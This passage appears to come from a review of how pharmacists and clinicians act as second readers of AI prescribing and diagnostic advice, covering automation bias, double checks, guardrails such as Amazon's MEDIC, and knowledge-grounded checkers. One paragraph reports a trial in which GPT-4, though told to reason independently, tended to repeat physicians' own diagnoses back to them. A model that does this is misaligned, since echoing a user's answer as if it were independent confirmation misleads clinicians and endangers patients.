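Other researchers have tested models on prepared questions, which makes it easier to include many kinds of error. In April 2026, Huang, Sun and Liu asked five chatbots to list everything wrong with each of 100 prescriptions from a Chinese national competition for pharmacists (*Performance of large language models in prescription review*, 2026). The prescriptions contained 270 known problems. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found 70% of them, and ChatGPT came last with 45%. The ChatGPT version was gpt-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the ranking is weak evidence of how OpenAI's current systems would perform.

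The models had different weaknesses, as the detection rates for three of them show.

| Type of problem | Kimi | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or usage (94 problems) | 74% | 79% | 64% |
| Drug interaction (33) | 61% | 39% | 73% |
| Drug does not fit the diagnosis (41) | 59% | 54% | 17% |

Qwen's 17% is surprising, because the smaller Qwen model in Liu and colleagues' study flagged all 51 prescriptions with this type of problem. The package inserts probably explain part of the difference, since they list each drug's approved uses. The scoring was also stricter in the competition test, where a model had to name the specific problem and give the right reason, while Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity by whether the AI flagged the prescription. The competition questions may be harder too. A hospital that used either figure to predict its own system's performance could be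 badly wrong.

The competition test also left false alarms out of the main score, so a model that flagged every drug on every prescription, with plausible reasons, could have scored very well. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are suitable only for preliminary screening and can't replace pharmacists or dedicated checking software, but they did not test pharmacists on the same questions.

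In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RxBench from pharmacists' training textbooks and tested 18 models on it. Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question version, and the leading models matched or beat them on some tasks. This appears to be a big change from a 2024 comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, in which GPT-4 averaged 5.23 on prescription review and licensed pharmacists averaged 9.90.

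The pharmacists took the exam without the references they can use at work, though. The textbook questions also supplied the relevant facts, whereas in a hospital a patient's kidney test results may be missing or out of date. Even a fair comparison of scores wouldn't show how many errors the model and the pharmacist both miss, so the top-scoring model may not be the best second reader.

### Evidence from routine use

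Studies of working clinics should be more informative than studies based on vignettes or exams. Researchers at Nanyang Business School in Singapore published one in September 2026 that covered about 2.8 million prescriptions and 1,700 doctors. *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई*, an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, describes software that compared each new drug with those the patient was already taking and warned the doctor of dangerous combinations before the prescription was final.

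According to the article, errors fell by 8.6%. A second article, Amar Ujala's *डिजिटल साथी*, instead reports that doctors identified and corrected 8.6% of potential errors. If that means 8.6% of the combinations the software warned about, doctors left more than nine in ten unchanged. They may have ignored useful warnings or had good reasons to keep the drugs together. The researchers analysed 2.8 million prescriptions, but the first article's headline wrongly says that this many were corrected.

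The benefit was greatest among doctors with many patients. Doctors also seem to have learned from the warnings, since over time they became more careful about risky combinations before an alert appeared. If so, the alerts improved doctors' own checking as well as adding a second check.

The study is less clearly evidence about AI. Both articles use the term, but neither explains how the software worked, and software that checks a fixed list of dangerous drug pairs could do everything they describe. The warnings also went to the prescriber, with no pharmacist to judge them. The study therefore supports warning doctors while they are writing a prescription, but it can't show how well a pharmacist works with a language model.

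*Integration of AI-powered Co-pilot Tools for Discharge Prescription Processing Efficiency* describes a tool that pharmacists in Singapore used on discharge prescriptions. The tool saved an average of 1.72 minutes per prescription, with results ranging from 1.36 minutes lost to 3.58 minutes saved. A faster review makes patients safer only if the pharmacist catches at least as many errors as before.

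### Whether the AI or the human reads first

In both pharmacist studies, the AI read the prescription first and the pharmacist saw its output from the start. The pharmacist could instead reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared these two orders, but for diagnosis, so the results may not carry over to prescription review.

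Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, physicians could see the model's diagnoses before giving their own. In the human-first group, they wrote down their answers, showed them to the model with the case, and then decided whether to change them. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group an answer came from.

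Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI read second and 85% when it read first. Both gains over working alone were statistically significant, but the roughly three-point difference between the two orders was not. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it can't rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

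That seems to favour letting the AI go first, at least when the AI is accurate. In this trial the AI scored about 87% by itself, so physicians who followed it closely would have done well. Following a less accurate model would lead to more errors. Even with this model, physicians in the human-first group did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after seeing the AI's answer, though they improved in 36%.

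In the human-first order, the model didn't always ignore the physician's answers while making its own analysis, although the researchers had told it to. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of sampled human-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues found this only after the trial, in a sample of 58 cases, but the difference is large. Physicians who took the model's agreement as independent confirmation would often have been seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

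An AI that screens prescriptions sees the prescriber's decision before it makes its own assessment. If the model tends to justify whatever dose it sees, it will miss more errors than its knowledge of drugs would suggest. A designer could guard against this by giving the model the patient's details and the name of the drug but not the dose. The model would work out a dose, and simple software would compare it with the order. This wouldn't help with duplicated drugs or dangerous combinations, since the model has to see the whole prescription to find those.

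A hospital can protect the pharmacist's verdict from the AI's influence more simply by hiding the AI's flags until the pharmacist has recorded a verdict. The pharmacist then has to read every order, including those the AI has passed. The hospital also gets a record of which errors each reader missed, which it could use to estimate how dependent their misses are. But this would probably use up much of the time the AI saves, so a hospital might reserve it for high-alert drugs such as insulin and anticoagulants, or apply it to a random sample of orders.

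### Orders without a flag

When the AI reviews prescriptions first, a busy pharmacist may concentrate on the flagged orders and barely read the rest. Liu and colleagues regard this as a real risk of their own system. The two junior pharmacists objected to none of the 136 prescriptions that the AI passed. Experts had judged all 136 to be correct, so the pharmacists were right, but they would have got the same result without reading them. Review times were shorter with AI for each of the 213 prescriptions, perhaps because the pharmacists no longer had to look up package inserts, or because they read less carefully.

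AHRQ PSNet's *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors* reports that medical students in a simulation were less likely to look up whether a drug was safe when decision support was on, even when the support was wrong. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals with too few pharmacists could let the model screen orders first and highlight the problematic ones for a pharmacist to review, which might make selective reading a policy at some hospitals.

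How much harm this does depends on the model and the pharmacist. The table uses the illustrative pharmacy with 500 wrong orders and assumes that pharmacists dismiss one true alert in 62, as they did in Liu and colleagues' study. It compares a very good model with one that finds 70% of errors, like the best in the competition test, and pairs each with a pharmacist who misses 45% of errors when working alone and with one who misses 10%. The figures for reading every order assume, optimistically, that the errors the model misses are no harder to spot than the rest.

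| Model's sensitivity | Pharmacist's usual miss rate | Errors missed without AI | With AI, reading every order | With AI, reading only flagged orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | 225 | 19 | 33 |
| 95% | 10% | 50 | 10 | 33 |
| 70% | 45% | 225 | 73 | 156 |
| 70% | 10% | 50 | 21 | 156 |

Even if pharmacists stop reading unflagged orders, the weaker pharmacist would let through fewer errors with either model than alone. The stronger pharmacist would also improve with the very good model, but would let through about three times as many errors with the 70% model as alone. The risk is therefore greatest in a hospital with excellent pharmacists and a mediocre model, and a trial on junior staff would not reveal it.

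Telling pharmacists to keep reading may not be enough, because they have little reason to when they so rarely find an error. If the very good model also has 90% specificity, it will pass 8,575 of the pharmacy's 10,000 orders, and only 25 of those will be wrong. At a minute per order, a pharmacist would read for an average of nearly six hours between errors.

Liu and colleagues recommend training pharmacists about this risk and regularly auditing unflagged prescriptions. Audits of real orders would have to be large, since a random sample of 350 would contain only about one error. The hospital could learn more by planting harmless fake errors among the orders the model has passed. If pharmacists catch far fewer of these than they would without AI, they have probably stopped reading unflagged orders carefully.

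## Clinicians as the second reader of AI advice

A physician who asks a language model for a dose and then decides whether to use it is acting as a second reader, and hospitals count on that physician to catch the model's mistakes. Hospitals have long relied on people in the same way by having one nurse check another's work before a dangerous drug reaches the patient. Research on those double checks gives an idea of how reliable a human second reader is even without software.

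### What a second nurse adds

The evidence that double checks prevent errors is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 hospital studies and rated only three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with a double check, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

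Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed. A nurse can prime a colleague by holding up a syringe and saying "5 mg of morphine, all right?"

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* (2019) that hospitals should keep double checks for selected drugs. ISMP considers the results positive in both of the good studies that measured errors. In an observational study, errors were less likely when nurses double-checked. In a randomised simulation, double checks were better than single checks at catching a wrong vial and somewhat better at catching a wrong weight-based dose.

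ISMP also points out that all seven studies that compared error rates, regardless of quality, found fewer errors with a double check. That is unlikely to be chance, but the studies could share a bias, for example if careful wards both double-check more often and make fewer mistakes. ISMP argues more convincingly that most of the studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent, so their weak results provide little evidence about independent checks.

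In the simulation, a second reader could also do harm. When an inexperienced nurse suspected an error, a more experienced colleague sometimes talked the nurse out of acting on the suspicion.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) recorded which checks were independent in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these, and nurses did one for more than 93% of them. But only 36 of the checks were independent (1% of the doses that required one), and the rest were primed. A check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

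Where the hospital required double checks, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so double checks may still have a useful benefit. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to show much about whether independent checks work.

The hospital left the choice to nurses for the other 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, a significant difference. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, and a colleague who hears it will know where to look. But nurses were also more likely to do these optional checks when they weren't multitasking, and the lack of multitasking could have reduced errors by itself.

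### Why nurses skip or rush the check

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and what might help. The main reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse nearby. Nurses were also less likely to ask for a check when they knew the drug well, and some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones.

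In one study in the review, researchers watched nurses at a British children's hospital go through 15 steps of a double check. The nurses did 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time, but they independently recalculated the dose less than a third of the time. Recalculating takes more effort than reading a label aloud to a colleague, but it is the step where a second, separate answer is most useful.

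Lack of time can't fully explain why clinicians skip parts of a double check. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of staff at Lausanne University Hospital to prepare morphine for a mannequin. The room contained four planted errors, including an expired bottle and a recorded opioid allergy. The staff had no other patients to look after, the trainers had briefed them on the exercise, and their department already required an independent double check for opioids. Even so, the median pair did only one of the seven parts of a proper double check. Slightly under half checked the dose and 9% checked the route. Between 37% and 45% of the pairs missed each planted error.

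Physicians and nursing staff missed different things. Three-quarters of the physician pairs noticed the allergy, compared with 47% of the nursing pairs. Nursing pairs were better at noticing the expired bottle (69% to 46%). A nurse and a physician working together might therefore catch more problems than a pair from the same profession, though the exercise included no mixed pairs.

Zhao and colleagues found that training with feedback, visual reminders and barcode-based audits could get nurses to do more of the required checks, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Westbrook and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital can raise compliance without catching more errors.

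### Physicians who see a wrong answer

Clinicians who read AI advice are also usually doing primed checks, because they see the AI's answer before forming their own. The same concern applies to physician review of AI prescription renewals in Utah.

A group led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

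Physicians with the altered recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They listed the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group. Only three of their six cases contained an error, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

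GPT-4o, the model in the trial, is now old, but its age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how well physicians caught them.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would lower accuracy. The trial can't rule this out, because it compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice. It would have needed a third group who got the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook to show that physicians are especially trusting of machines.

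The objection that a colleague's mistake would have misled the physician too bears more on the remedy than on the size of the danger, since the patient gets the wrong treatment either way. But if wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will probably not be enough, and it would make more sense to have them reach their own answer before they see the AI's advice.

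Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

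Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the traffic light gives physicians assessments from three more models as well as reminding them to think. The physicians may have scrutinised the doubtful cases more closely, or they may simply have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. If they simply trusted it, the cues would fail whenever the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

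Both trials tested diagnosis, and the results may not carry over to medication. Checking a dose should be easier in one way, because a reference book usually gives the answer. But a pharmacist may have only a minute for each order, while physicians in the first trial had more than ten minutes for each case. Pharmacists in Ong and colleagues' study did worse on dosing errors when they had a model's help, and they may have been misled in a similar way.

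### When prescribing software stays silent

The most direct evidence about medication comes from research on older, simpler software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the software warned about that drug. In others, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the students knew they had no checking software.

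The researchers warned the students that alerts had occasionally been wrong and told them always to check the drug reference built into the system.

| Checking software | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug | Scenarios in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed far more errors with faulty software than with no software. In nearly two-thirds of the scenarios with a false alarm, they also left out a drug the patient needed. Leaving out a needed drug can be as harmful as giving a wrong one.

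The students' usual miss rate was 49.1%, and it rose to 77.8% when the software had missed the error. By Yang and Park's formula, the students' degree of dependence on the software was about 56%, slightly above THERP's "high" level. The researchers assigned the scenarios to the three conditions at random, so the errors that the faulty software missed were no harder than the others. The dependence must therefore come from how the students reacted to the software. In a real hospital, errors that are hard for both the software and the clinician would increase the dependence.

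Silence may not explain the whole effect, though. Every scenario with faulty software also had a false alarm, and a student who had just dealt with that alarm may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking.

Zwaan and colleagues' objection is weaker here because the software gave no wrong information about the dangerous drug, and the study compared using the software with having none. Unless the false alarm explains the difference, the students seem to have treated the lack of a warning as approval.

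These results don't justify switching the software off. If students always reacted as they did in this study, software that caught more than about 41% of errors would reduce the number they missed. With software that caught 90%, they would miss about 15% of errors, and the software would also have missed roughly half of those. But people may react differently to better software. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more heavily on highly accurate automation, which makes its rare failures harder to notice.

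Experienced prescribers might do better than students, few of whom had any training in electronic prescribing, but they are probably not immune. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* also noted that people could rely too much on these systems.

Surprisingly, neither interruptions nor complicated cases made the students' over-reliance worse. Complicated cases may have had no effect because they were hardly any harder than simple ones. Students without software missed 48.3% of the errors in complicated cases and 45.8% in simple ones.

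### Pharmacists who check pills with AI

Researchers at the University of Michigan have studied a later check, in which a pharmacist confirms that a bottle contains the right pills. Their AI identifies pills from a photograph. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled bottles with a reference image and accept or reject each bottle. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it.

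The AI showed half the pharmacists only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was, made by running its prediction 50 times with random parts of the network switched off. The chart showed a single green peak if the 50 results agreed, and was flat and multicoloured if they varied.

The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images that made it fail more often so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. Its advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles. The table shows the share of bottles that pharmacists judged correctly.

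| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues have very weak evidence for their conclusion that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists when the AI approves the wrong pills. Each pharmacist checked only two bottles where this happened, so the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% accuracy is a difference of two decisions, 25 correct out of 30 versus 23.

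The results for false alarms are firmer, with 240 decisions in each group. When the AI flagged the right pills as wrong, pharmacists in both AI groups were more likely to reject them than pharmacists without AI, though those who saw the uncertainty chart were misled less often.

Pharmacists who saw the chart also rejected more bottles in general, including correct ones that the AI had approved, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1%, compared with 94.2% with the AI but no chart and 91.3% without AI). Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong pills and the AI is always right. At the rates in the table, pharmacists with the chart would catch about six more of the 150 and wrongly reject about 500 more correct ones. That might be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, since a wrongly rejected bottle only has to be checked again. Normal use would probably produce fewer false rejections,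 because the researchers chose unusually difficult images and the AI would be uncertain less often.

The unaided results are an imperfect baseline because pharmacists saw different images without AI. They caught 81.2% of the wrong bottles, while people in an earlier simulation caught between 88.2% and 94.2%, according to *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*. The AI group that saw the chart was also about seven years younger on average than the other AI group, which may partly explain why it was faster.

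In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of the same 30 pharmacists. They directed 19% to 26% of their glances at the AI's output, but looked at the filled bottle as many times as they did without AI. They looked at the original images for longer when the advice was wrong, and also when the AI displayed its uncertainty.

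These pharmacists seem to have kept checking, whereas the students in Lyell and colleagues' study often did not. Much of this difference may be explained by how long checking took. The pharmacists saw the pills right next to the AI's assessment and could compare them in about five seconds, while the students had to open a drug reference and read it.

If so, software should put the evidence beside the advice. For the man with the clot, it would show his weight, his latest kidney result and the dosing rule next to the proposed dose of enoxaparin. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* gives this idea some support from chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, people given easily verified explanations looked back at the X-ray more often and were less likely to accept the advice without checking. They also seemed to reject more wrong advice, but the researchers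 did not treat that as a firm result.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded one should make the clinician's check more independent, but studies of this approach have had mixed results. For diagnosis, Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between answering first and seeing the AI's view first. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two more studies. Yin and colleagues found that physicians were more accurate when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues found the reverse for veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds once they had given an answer.

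This stubbornness is the design's main weakness, because an independent first answer is useful only if the clinician is willing to change it when the AI is right.

Answering first also takes longer and depends on people following the procedure. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 physicians told to answer first did not fully follow the instructions. Some of them gave the AI only the case, without their own answers. Excluding those six physicians, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case. More people would probably take shortcuts on a busy ward, as nurses do with double checks.

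Kim and colleagues tested a version that interrupts less. Fifty pharmacists did the pill-checking task, and in one part of it the AI stayed silent unless it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. The researchers measured the pharmacists' trust in the AI, but not whether this arrangement made them more accurate. Trust fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right pills, and by about 16 when the pharmacist had seen the same bad advice from the start.

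Such a system could annoy people by interrupting them when they are right. In the paper's study, the AI interrupted 1,031 times, and the pharmacist had been right in 837 of those cases. But the researchers had made the AI much less accurate than usual. The pharmacists' first answers were wrong about 5% of the time. If the AI were wrong 1.5% of the time, and its errors were independent of the pharmacists', it would be right in more than three-quarters of the disagreements. A hospital should therefore work out how often its own software would be right in disagreements before letting it interrupt anyone.

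The same counts show that answering first doesn't make two readers fully independent. Before seeing any advice, pharmacists accepted 9% of the wrong bottles that the AI had recognised as wrong and 24% (22 of 90) of those it had approved. Some pills look so alike that both the person and the software confuse them. By Yang and Park's formula, the degree of dependence is about 16%, close to THERP's "moderate" level. This estimate is rough because it is based on few errors. It also depends on how the paper's table is interpreted, because the labels for the AI's two kinds of mistake don't match the number of trials of each kind.

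### Showing the reasons but not the answer

Software could also hide its answer and show only its reasons. For the man with the clot, it might show that his kidneys are failing and that the kidneys clear enoxaparin, and leave the physician to work out the dose. The physician would get the most important fact but would have no dose to copy.

Gajos and Mamykina compared giving people only an explanation with giving them both a recommendation and an explanation, either before or after they decided. Lester and colleagues report that all three arrangements made people's decisions more accurate, but only the explanation alone also helped them learn. That is encouraging for physicians who will have to prescribe when the software is down.

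Prescribing would be a harder test. An explanation draws attention to what it mentions. If the software did not account for the man's kidneys, its explanation would cover only his weight and the standard dose, and the physician might overlook his kidneys too. Hiding the number would not address omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice.

### Planting errors for the reader to find

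A hospital could plant errors among the orders that the AI passes, so that pharmacists who read carefully find errors more often. With the very good model described earlier, a pharmacist would otherwise find an error only about once every six hours. If the hospital replaced about one in 100 of the passed orders with a planted error, the pharmacist would find an error about every hour and a quarter.

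A planted error should go in an order for a fictitious patient, or the software should block the order if the pharmacist approves it. Otherwise the test could injure a real patient.

Hannou and colleagues' exercise shows that planted errors can expose weak checking in a simulation. It is less clear whether they improve checking. After the session, 79% of the staff rated their knowledge of safety checks as high, up from 22%, but the researchers did not measure whether staff made or missed fewer errors on the ward.

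Lyell and colleagues report that, with other kinds of automation, researchers have tried exposing people to automation failures, training them about automation bias and prompting them to verify, all with little success. This is partly because some people look at the information that would reveal an automation mistake and still don't notice it. Until someone shows that planted errors keep pharmacists alert, planting them is easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors a pharmacist misses.

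### Saving checks for the drugs that need them

Independent checks take time, so a hospital that requires them for everything will probably get primed checks instead. ISMP recommends doing fewer checks properly, reserving them for selected high-risk tasks, patients and drugs. It advises against requiring them even for every high-alert drug. If a hospital double-checked only one dose in ten, the 107 hours that Westbrook and colleagues measured per 1,000 doses would fall to about 11. Even if each check then took twice as long, the hospital would save most of that time.

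Few researchers have tested this selective approach. By ISMP's count, only two of the 13 studies in the Koyama review looked at double checks limited to the most dangerous drugs. Doses that nurses chose to double-check had a lower error rate, but this is indirect support at best because the nurses picked those doses themselves.

If AI software requests a clinician's check only when its confidence is low, nobody will check its high-confidence errors. A fixed list of drugs that always require a check, including insulin and anticoagulants, avoids this problem for those drugs.

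For the drugs on the list, the second reader should start from the patient, not the proposed dose. For the man with the clot, that means working out the enoxaparin dose from his weight and kidney function. Weighing him again would also protect against a wrong weight in the record.

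## Automatic limits and second models that check AI output

Human second readers are slow and miss many errors, so designers also use software to check AI advice before a clinician sees it. The check may be a fixed limit, such as a maximum dose, or another model that reviews the first model's answer. A second model can catch errors that no fixed limit covers, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

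### Fixed limits

The simplest limit is a dose range. The software looks up the lowest and highest acceptable doses for the drug, often adjusted for the patient's weight, age or kidney function, and checks whether the proposed dose falls between them. An AI tool might propose 176 mg of enoxaparin for the man with the clot because someone recorded his weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A limit in milligrams per kilogram would let this dose through, because the software would calculate the limit from the same wrong weight. An absolute limit of, say, 150 mg would stop it. That limit would also stop a correct dose for a patient who really weighs 170 kg, so the hospital needs a way to approve exceptions.

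Allergy checks need a table that shows which drugs are related. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the order is for amoxicillin, the table has to show that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Interaction checks look up pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and they miss a pair if the patient's medication list leaves out one of the drugs.

A hospital can also restrict an AI tool to a list of permitted drugs. This is safer than a list of forbidden drugs, because the software blocks a new drug until someone has reviewed it.

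None of these limits works if the software can't identify the drug in an order, perhaps because of a misspelling. The software should then prompt the pharmacist to check the drug by hand, as Liu and colleagues' software did.

### Warnings and hard stops

When an order breaks a limit, the software can show a warning that the clinician may dismiss, or it can block the order with a hard stop. Clinicians dismiss many warnings. According to figures cited in Pharmacy Times, pharmacists override between nearly half and almost all of theirs. Some overrides are correct, for example when the physician has already lowered a dose to allow for a drug interaction. But someone who dismisses dozens of unimportant warnings a day may also dismiss an important one.

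A hard stop keeps clinicians from overriding an alert but can delay treatment. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia medical centers. It applied to orders combining warfarin, an anticoagulant, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed immediately.

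A hard stop on AI advice is less risky than one on a clinician's order, because the clinician can still write the order if the software withholds a suggestion. Limits on AI output can therefore be much stricter than limits on clinicians, as long as the clinician knows that the software has withheld something and has time to do the work by hand.

### Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC system

Amazon Pharmacy used this approach for the narrow task of turning physicians' directions into plain instructions for patients. The directions often arrive in shorthand or with typing errors. A technician retypes them, and a pharmacist checks the result. A small error at this stage can cause a fatal overdose, for example if methotrexate is labeled for use once a day when the physician prescribed it once a week.

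Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, which suggests wording to the technician. Hundreds of pharmacy rules first expand abbreviations and correct errors in the physician's text. A small language model labels the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information, but writes no text itself. Fixed rules then assemble the labelled parts into a sentence and fill some gaps from a drug catalogue.

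The last stage also has five guardrails. MEDIC makes no suggestion if:

- a part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet;
- the model finds more than one value for the same part;
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one;
- there is no frequency;
- there is no dose for a tablet or capsule.

These guardrails check that the directions are complete and consistent, but not whether the drug suits the patient. If the physician ordered enoxaparin twice a day for the man with failing kidneys, MEDIC could copy the mistake exactly into the directions.

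The team compared MEDIC with two alternatives on 1,200 past prescriptions. They counted suggestions that would have caused a near miss, meaning an error that the pharmacist catches and sends back. Amazon kept the rates confidential, so the paper gives only ratios. The best version of Claude, a general language model that the team had not trained for the task, made 4.38 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. In one case, Claude added an insulin dose at bedtime. A model trained on 1.5 million Amazon directions made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC.

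MEDIC's advantage over the Amazon-trained model came from its guardrails, which blocked suggestions for about 20% of the prescriptions (Amazon rounded the figure to the nearest 20%). On the rest, the Amazon-trained model made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. About 62% of that model's errors must therefore have been on the prescriptions that MEDIC's guardrails blocked, and its confidence scores gave no useful warning of them. By these figures, showing the Amazon-trained model's answers only when MEDIC's guardrails allowed a suggestion would have been safer than either system alone. The comparison favors MEDIC, though, because a technician has to type the blocked directions by hand and may make mistakes.

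Amazon then used MEDIC in its live pharmacy. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the previous software, which combined rules and machine learning. This was a before-and-after study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Near misses are also counted only when someone catches them, so if pharmacists began to trust the typed directions and read them less carefully, the count would fall even if errors didn't. The study did not measure errors that reached patients.

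MEDIC could also compare the technician's typing with the physician's original text. It flagged 95.1% of past near misses in an offline test, but its performance differed in live use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

MEDIC is now a historical example, and newer models have replaced the ones it competed with. *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* (Waikar, 2025), published by Stanford's business school, repeats the 33% figure but gives no newer results. Researchers have since applied the same idea, in which fixed rules constrain a model that interprets text, to the harder question of whether a prescription is right for the patient.

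### Checking a model's claims against a knowledge base

One such system, PharmGraph-Auditor, reviews prescriptions without relying on drug information from the language model's training (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*).

For the man with the clot, a language model would first list the checks his prescription needs, including one on the enoxaparin dose. Fixed code would then search a database of dosing rules. One drug may have dozens of rules, so a decision tree would select the most specific one that fits him, the rule for severe kidney impairment. A language model would compare the order with that rule and write a report that links each finding to its source text. If the record had no kidney result, the report should list this as an information gap instead of approving or rejecting the dose.

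The database stores numerical limits in tables, which are good for finding every dose rule that applies below a certain level of kidney function. It stores relationships between drugs in a graph, which is better for tracing a drug to its ingredients and then to a class that the patient is allergic to.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 real hospital cases with five checks each. A senior pharmacist reviewed the cases from memory and then again using the database. The second review found 37 errors, which served as the reference standard. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

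| Reviewer | Errors found (of 37) | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Hospital's rule-based software | 25 | 23 | 52% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more error than software that the hospital had maintained for over 20 years, but it raised less than half as many false alarms.

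The comparison also favours PharmGraph-Auditor because the pharmacist who set the reference standard used the same database. Both might overlook a danger that was missing from the database, and the test would not count this as an error. The same pharmacist also decided which alarms were right, so the pharmacist's perfect record on false alarms is less impressive than it looks.

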